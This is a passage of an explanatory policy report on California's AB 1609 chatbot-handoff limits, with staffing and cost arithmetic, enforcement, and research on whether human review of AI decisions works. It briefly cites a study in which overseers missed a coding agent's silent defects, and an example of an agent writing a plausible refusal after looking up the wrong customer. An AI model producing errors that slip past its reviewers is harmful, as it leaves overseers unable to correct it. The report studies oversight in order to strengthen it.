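The Communications Workers of America, whose District 9 sponsored AB 1609, argued that customers get trapped in scripted loops or lose the call after a long wait. People who cannot reach a service they need may risk their health or their job. The union also argued that AI tools displace workers. It has an interest in companies employing more agents, but others report the same frustration. *Customer service chatbots* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a paper by the polling firm Ipsos in which 35 percent of respondents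 said chatbots solved their problems effectively and 85 percent said they usually needed a person.

A coalition of banks, insurers, technology firms and other businesses opposed the bill. Its June letter, CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), argued that time limits would rush agents, cause errors and make it harder to put urgent calls first. An April letter from CalChamber gave the good example of a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to move the pension savings. The agent has to check the death, the caller's identity and the caller's legal authority, and a rushed agent may hand the money to a thief.

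The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected to the five-minute version. In its testimony, *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), it argued that companies use chatbots partly because demand goes up and down. It preferred a standard based on whether customers get their problems solved, by a person or by software. That standard is closer to what customers want than a time limit, but it is much harder to verify, since some customers give up. Someone accused of fraud may also need a hearing even when the company considers the matter resolved.

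The coalition got much of what it asked the legislature for, including permission for companies to use callbacks and appointments. An April draft let the customer choose between an appointment and speaking to a person as soon as possible. Under the final text, a business can comply by offering either, so it may never have to answer anyone within 15 minutes. A next-day appointment is a decent option for a billing question, and less hassle than staying on hold, but a bad one for somebody whose card has just stopped working.

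### How many agents it takes

If a company gets 200 requests an hour to reach a person, and each takes an agent 10 minutes, the work takes 2,000 minutes an hour, or the full time of 33.3 agents. With 33 agents the queue keeps growing. A 34th agent keeps it finite but leaves almost no slack to catch up when requests arrive unevenly.

The usual way to calculate the waits is the Erlang C formula, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges a century ago. Let λ be the number of requests an hour, μ the number one agent can finish in an hour, N the number of agents, and a = λ / μ the workload. Then let

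T = (a^N / N!) × N / (N − a),

and let S be the sum of a^k / k! for every k from 0 to N − 1. The chance that a customer has to wait at all is

C = T / (S + T),

and the chance of waiting longer than t hours is C × e^(−(Nμ − λ)t). The average wait, in hours, is C / (Nμ − λ). Here λ is 200, μ is 6 and a is 33.3.

| Agents | Average wait | Wait over 5 minutes | Wait over 15 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
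| 34 | 13.0 minutes | 62% | 32% |
| 35 | 4.2 minutes | 30% | 6% |
| 36 | 2.1 minutes | 15% | 1% |
| 37 | 1.2 minutes | 7% | 0.2% |
| 40 | 0.3 minutes | 0.7% | almost none |

Thirty-six agents, two more than the minimum, could connect 99 percent of customers within 15 minutes. Connecting the same share within the original five-minute limit would take 40. The formula assumes that nobody hangs up, so real waits would be somewhat shorter, partly because some customers would give up.

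Surges are harder to manage. If requests jump to 300 an hour for one hour, 36 agents can handle 216 of them in that time, and the last customer in the queue waits about 23 minutes. To hold that wait to 15 minutes, the company would need at least 40 agents, or it could keep 36 and offer about 30 of the 300 callers an appointment. The final act allows appointments, which largely answers the objection that companies would always have to staff for peak demand.

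Small operations pay more per request. Handling 20 requests an hour would fill only 3.3 agents' time, but it takes six agents to get 99 percent of customers through within 15 minutes. At $30 an hour per agent, that costs $9 a request, compared with $5.40 for the larger company. This is the best argument for a size threshold, although request volume would be a better measure than revenue.

### Who pays for them

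The larger company's 36 agents cost it $1,080 an hour. Over 2,500 opening hours a year that is $2.7 million, or a little over half a percent of revenue if the company just passes the $500 million threshold. If it has a million customers and passes on the whole cost, each pays $2.70 a year. A company that already employs some of these agents would have less to pass on. Competitors below the threshold don't face the duty, so the company's owners may have to absorb part of the cost.

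Most of that money pays for the conversations. Raising the number of agents from 34 to 36 costs the company only $60 an hour, or 30 cents a request, and saves the average customer about 11 minutes. If an hour of a customer's time is worth $20, the 200 customers who call each hour save about $730 worth of time. A company that counts only its own costs has little reason to spend the $60, because the savings go to its customers.

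The larger risk for companies is that more people will ask for a person. If easy access raises requests from 200 to 300 an hour all day, the company needs more than 50 agents. Doctorow advises companies that dislike this expense to make fewer mistakes, which would help where mistakes cause the calls.

Agents could also end up with faster, more stressful work. Cutting each conversation from ten minutes to nine reduces the workload from 33.3 agents to 30. That saves the company more than the two extra agents cost, so a manager under pressure to meet the time limit will be tempted to hurry agents. The coalition's warning about rushed agents is therefore plausible, though the limit doesn't force any company to rush them.

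*California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the software vendors Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handovers to a person into their products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes. So Zendesk's customers don't pay twice for a failed chat, but Zendesk now earns more when its AI handles a conversation without a handover.

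### What the person must be able to change

AB 1609 defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides customer service or support for the business. The definition does not require the agent to have authority to change anything. In a June letter, CalChamber asked the legislature to clarify whether any live representative would do or only one able to resolve the issue. The final text does not include that clarification, and under its plain wording any live representative seems to be enough.

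Such a rule would not have helped Lukács, the Facebook subscriber, or Jake Moffatt, who both reached a person without getting the problem fixed.

The one-hour limit on total waiting may help a little, because it includes time in "escalation queues". In the earlier example of tiered service, a customer with a $45 claim settled for $20 because they valued the time and patience needed to reach a manager at $30, more than the $25 they would gain. If waiting were the only hassle and the customer valued an hour at $20, the limit would make it worthwhile to reach the manager, and the company would have to pay the full $45. But the act doesn't require the company to have a manager whom customers can reach.

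Letting every agent change every decision would be risky, because thieves could target any agent able to unlock any account. The pension example shows the same danger. A better rule would require the first person either to settle the case or to pass it, with the customer's evidence, to someone who can, and would set a deadline for the answer. AB 1609 limits how long a customer waits to talk to someone, but not how long the company can take to fix the problem. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has one month to respond to a request for human intervention. That is slow for a frozen account, but the deadline at least covers the response itself.

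### Whether the decision waits

None of the six laws in the table automatically suspends a decision while a person reviews it, which can matter more than the quality of the review to someone who needs the money this week.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that an agency must offer a hearing before it cuts off welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards, partly because those benefits do not depend on financial need. The *Mathews* test weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of error, how much additional procedure would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government. These factors are close to L, p, r and c in the review rule.

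The choice can also be put as a calculation. Let p be the share of decisions that are wrong, h the harm to a wronged person from acting before the review, and g the loss from holding off when the decision was right. Waiting is better when

p × h > (1 − p) × g.

When HMRC stopped Child Benefit for families it thought had emigrated, about 61 percent turned out to be eligible. Paying an ineligible family for four more weeks would have cost about £108, so waiting to suspend payments was better if a wrongful suspension did more than about £69 of harm. Suppose a bank freezes accounts it suspects thieves are using, 20 percent of them wrongly, and leaving a thief's account open during the review would lose $500. Waiting would be better only if a wrongful freeze cost an honest customer more than $2,000.

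Lawmakers can also suspend part of a decision. A bank might block large transfers but leave enough money available for rent and food. A platform might hide a disputed post but keep the account open. Similarly, an American rule makes banks credit disputed withdrawals during a long investigation. The bank bears the cost of the delay, which gives it a reason to finish.

### Who enforces it, and what a violation costs

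Customers cannot sue under AB 1609. Supporters of that choice can argue that allowing lawsuits might bring many claims over 16-minute waits, most worth very little to the customer. But prosecutors first have to find out about the violations. The Reason Foundation noted that the early bill did not require companies to record their response times, so the state would have had to prove its case from complaints. The final act still doesn't require records, and the legislature dropped the complaints process. Doctorow adds that California generally bars recording a call without the other side's consent, so customers would have trouble collecting evidence themselves.

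The good faith standard makes violations even harder to prove. In April, the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis called the term vague. The final text gives companies a defence if they use "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that they designed to achieve compliance, so a company with a sensible staffing plan could often miss the limit without breaking the law. That is fair to a company facing an unexpected surge, but it also protects a company whose low-cost plan looks reasonable.

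The state can choose whether to enforce the act. The Senate Appropriations Committee estimates that the Department of Justice would need at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year if it hired staff to enforce the act, and probably nothing if it brought no cases. In Europe, anyone can complain to a data protection regulator about a breach of Article 22, and the regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

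Whether AB 1609's penalties are large or trivial depends on what counts as one violation. CalChamber asked the legislature to specify that the state could not count each call separately, but the final text leaves this unclear. Staffing at 36 agents instead of 34 costs the company in the example $150,000 a year. If a year of slow answers were a single first violation, the company could avoid that expense and pay a $5,000 penalty instead. If each late call were a violation, 16 of them would cost the company up to $155,000, and with 34 agents it would have about 64 late calls every hour.

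## Testing whether the human review is real

A deployer can comply with a duty to provide human review by employing someone who looks at every case and changes nothing. Even a diligent reviewer may do this. Someone with 120 cases in a 450-minute working day has under four minutes for each, which may not be long enough to read the file. Some reviewers lack the authority to overturn the software. Others see only the data it used, so they repeat its mistakes. Some are paid by the number of cases they close. People who have agreed with the software hundreds of times, and were nearly always right to, also tend to keep agreeing, an over-reliance that researchers call automation bias. Spatola argues that deadlines and productivity targets make it a rational habit, because questioning the software takes time and brings the official little benefit.

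### Experts and a wrong score

Teachers mark work for a living, so they are a good test of whether expertise helps reviewers catch errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already labelled right or wrong, and a suggested score of 5 out of 10. The score was deliberately wrong. Teachers were randomly assigned to see work with either four right answers, which deserved an 8, or one right answer, which deserved a 2. Within each group, some teachers were told that the score came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI grader. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

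The researchers measured how far that mark was from the deserved one. A teacher who left the harsh 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the 5 were about 1.4 points off on average, and those who thought an AI had given it were about 1.6 points off. After adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and backgrounds, the average error was 0.3 points, or 22 percent, larger under the AI label. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

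An unduly harsh mark resembles a wrongful action, so this result suggests that reviewers defer to software most when it has wronged someone. But the label seems to matter less than the wrong score. Even teachers who blamed a colleague and had the labelled answers in front of them left nearly half of the harsh error in place and more than half of the generous one. Some of that may be ordinary disagreement about marking, which can't be separated out because no group marked the work without a suggested score.

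The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although some of the comparisons between groups are uncertain. An employer might well choose such people as reviewers. It is less clear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues think teachers took the AI's harshness as a sign of competence, but on average the teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's. The marks did not affect any real student, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a benefits office.

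Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, researchers at the European Commission, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. They followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whichever AI they had. Because they rejected fair advice as readily as discriminatory advice, their 45 percent rejection rate does not show that their review was effective. According to the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), using the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions, which the reviewers had not done themselves.

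People are also less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so takes extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this result from *Bias in the Loop* (2025), in which 2,784 participants checked an AI's suggested entries for tables of emissions data. Participants who disliked AI corrected more of its mistakes and were more accurate overall, but they also changed more entries that were right. The accuracy of the AI's suggestions in the first three tables made no difference to how participants treated those in the next seven.

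A warning may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93 percent of the participants warned about the risk of error later said they had noticed mistakes, compared with 82 percent of the others, though noticing a mistake is easier than overruling it.

### What oversight policies assumed

Governments required human oversight long before most of this evidence existed. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. Washington State allows some uses of facial recognition only if high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review". Green found that the vast majority of research suggested people could not reliably provide the oversight such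 policies required. The policies could therefore make things worse, because an agency could adopt a faulty algorithm, assign an official to oversee it and treat the problem as solved.

Research published since then is more mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of work on judges and algorithms, reports that judges in one study followed a risk score's recommendations 70 percent of the time, while several other studies found frequent overrides. Overrides do not always help. In one set of cases, they were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also found mixed results, including cases in which human operators identified a system's errors.

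The best recent result comes from a tool that supports the reviewer's own judgement. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people checking debt cases in which a court may rule against someone who never responded to the lawsuit. With an AI assistant that cited passages in the file, their accuracy rose by 6 percent and the time they spent on each requirement fell by over 25 percent. The citations may have helped, because checking an answer against them is quicker than working it out from scratch.

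### Why attention costs more when errors are rare

Employers usually can't see how carefully a reviewer reads, so they may pay a bonus for each error caught. Suppose checking a case properly takes three minutes longer than approving it unread, which costs $1 at a wage of $20 an hour, and a proper check catches 80 percent of errors. If the software errs in 1 case in 20, a careful reviewer catches an error in 4 percent of cases, so a bonus of $25 makes the effort worthwhile. If the software improves until it errs in 1 case in 1,000, the bonus has to rise to $1,250.

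| Per 1,000 cases | 1 error in 20 | 1 error in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors a careful reviewer catches | 40 | 0.8 |
| Bonus needed per error caught | $25 | $1,250 |
| Total bonuses for errors caught | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total if the deployer pays for correct results instead | $24,750 | $1,249,750 |

A reviewer who handles 60 cases a day would wait about a month for each of the larger bonuses in the third row, and many people would stop bothering. The deployer also has to know that the software was wrong, so somebody else has to check the case.

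Paying reviewers for every case that turns out right, as many quality schemes do, is simpler but very expensive, because a reviewer who approves everything is already right in 999 cases out of 1,000. To make careful work worth an extra $1 a case, the deployer would have to pay $1,250 for each correct result. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists ways a firm might rationally respond, including delaying better AI, accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system because it keeps reviewers attentive.

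Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem affects any payment scheme based only on whether the final results are correct. They propose planting errors and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If 5 percent of the cases in the queue are planted errors, a $25 bonus keeps the reviewer careful no matter how good the software gets. Their tests on survey and protein data assumed that people respond to money as the theory predicts, so real reviewers might behave differently.

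Planted errors keep reviewers attentive, but they do not make every review worth its cost. In the example, the bonuses come to about $1,050 for every 1,000 real cases, in which the reviewer catches 0.8 real errors, or about $1,300 per error caught. That would be worth paying to catch a wrongful fraud charge but not a late parcel.

### The employee who takes the blame

A reviewer who misses an error may bear some of the consequences. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2016) compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator, who had little control over the technology.

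In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin gives the example of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had not classified the pedestrian correctly. The safety driver, who was streaming a television show at the time, was charged with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. The driver was partly to blame, and Uber did pay, so the example shows how people divide blame more than how they divide money. But Uber had given the driver a job that people do badly, watching a mostly reliable machine for hours.

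A cost ledger should therefore include a row for what employees lose, such as wages, legal fees or a clean record. Reviewers can't cover a large loss unless they are very well paid, so penalizing them will rarely reduce what the wronged person bears. It can still protect the deployer's reputation, which weakens one of the deployer's motives to fix the software.

Blame also changes how reviewers decide. Htin describes social workers who are blamed for ignoring the data if they override a risk score and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing bias if they follow the score and it discriminates. If they are blamed more often for overriding, agreeing with the score is the safer choice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore lists as a condition of real oversight that overriding the system should not harm the career of someone judged on throughput. Htin would hold deployers negligent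 if they put a person in the loop without designing the job so that the person can catch errors. A court might have judges enter their reasoning before they see a risk score, and employers could train reviewers on the system's failures.

### Checks an auditor can run

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to produce evidence that its planned human oversight works and win public approval. Some of that evidence is paperwork, such as answers to the questions that *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) draws from the oversight rules in the EU's AI Act. The questions include whether reviewers can override the system outside a list of exceptions and how the deployer logs overrides. A deployer could answer all of these well and still have reviewers who correct nothing, so an auditor also needs to test what the reviewers do.

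The most direct test is for an auditor to put 100 decisions known to be wrong into the reviewers' normal queue, make sure that none takes effect, and count the corrections. If reviewers correct 30, their true correction rate is probably between about 21 and 39 percent, below the 80 percent assumed in the worked example. At a 30 percent correction rate, an $8 review of a case with an 8 percent risk prevents $9.60 of loss instead of $25.60. At 10 percent, it prevents $3.20, which is less than the review costs.

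Asking reviewers how well they are doing is no substitute for testing them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking an agent's finished output will not reliably catch its errors. When the reviewers oversee an agent, the auditor should therefore also plant errors in the intermediate steps, such as a lookup of the wrong customer before the agent writes a plausible refusal.

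A deployer can game this test by planting absurd errors, like a claimant aged 200, or by telling reviewers when the audit is on. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the software's past mistakes, which are hard to tell from ordinary cases. Even then, the test will somewhat overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because the deployer can reuse only mistakes that somebody caught.

Time per case is easier to measure. If a typical file takes six minutes to read and the median review lasts 40 seconds, reviewers can't be reading most files in full. But the people checking debt cases became both faster and more accurate, so a short review isn't always a bad one. Reviewers can game the measure by leaving a case open while they do something else, and a compulsory minimum time encourages this. Recording which documents they open helps a little.

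The override rate means little until the auditor compares it with the software's error rate in a random audit. If the software is wrong in 8 percent of cases and reviewers override 1 percent, they correct at most an eighth of the errors. But equal rates don't prove that the review works. Suppose 80 of 1,000 decisions are wrong and reviewers override 80, but only 20 of those were wrong. Sixty errors remain and 60 correct decisions have become wrong, so 120 people have the wrong result instead of 80. The auditor should therefore sample the overridden and upheld decisions separately. Managers can also raise the override rate by having staff change trivial details, so the auditor should count only changes that affect the outcome.

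An auditor can also check whether new evidence changes outcomes. If people who send a payslip or a doctor's letter succeed no more often than people who object without evidence, probably nobody is reading the attachments. A higher success rate is weaker evidence that someone is, since people with documents tend to have better cases. A more reliable test is to give reviewers pairs of test files that are identical except for one document that settles the matter. Deployers can make their figures look better by refusing evidence that is late or in the wrong format, so the auditor should count everything people sent, including what the deployer refused.

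The auditor can also check whether the deployer fixes similar mistakes after correcting one. To do this, the auditor takes a sample of successful challenges, works out what caused each error, finds other cases with the same cause and counts how many the deployer reopened. Centrelink would have failed this test during Robodebt because it corrected individual debts but kept averaging people's income. A deployer can hide the pattern by recording each reversal as a goodwill gesture or the result of new information, so the auditor should decide what caused the error without relying on the deployer's label.

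### When people are better off without a reviewer

Sometimes these checks will show that reviewers add errors or delay, as human underwriters seem to have done on complicated car loans. The deployer could then spend money on improving the review, but that money may do more good elsewhere.

For small sums, an automatic refund is often better for everyone. If 10 percent of refund claims are false and a review costs $8, paying every $40 claim loses an average of $4 per claim to false claimants. That is half the cost of a review, even if reviewers never made a mistake, and honest customers get their money immediately. On these figures, automatic refunds cost less than reviews for claims under $80. If word spreads and 30 percent of claims become false, that limit falls to about $27.

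Automated rechecks can help when they use information the first system lacked. HMRC staff used such information when they checked Child Benefit families against payroll records, and software could probably do much of that work before any payment stopped.

Software can also direct reviewers to the cases most likely to be wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for American food benefits. When reviewers corrected 60 percent of the real errors the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors by checking only flagged cases, and 24 reached it by combining flags with ordinary review. When reviewers corrected every flagged error, the totals rose to 21 and 27. The correction rates are assumptions, but the results suggest that ordinary review is still useful alongside the AI because it can find errors the AI missed.

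Automatic remedies work less well when the loss is not a small sum of money. A refund does not clear someone accused of fraud or bring back a banned trader's customers. Automatic remedies also work best when the deployer pays for them. Some platforms in China can leave merchants to pay for false refund claims, which gives the platforms less reason to notice when those claims increase.
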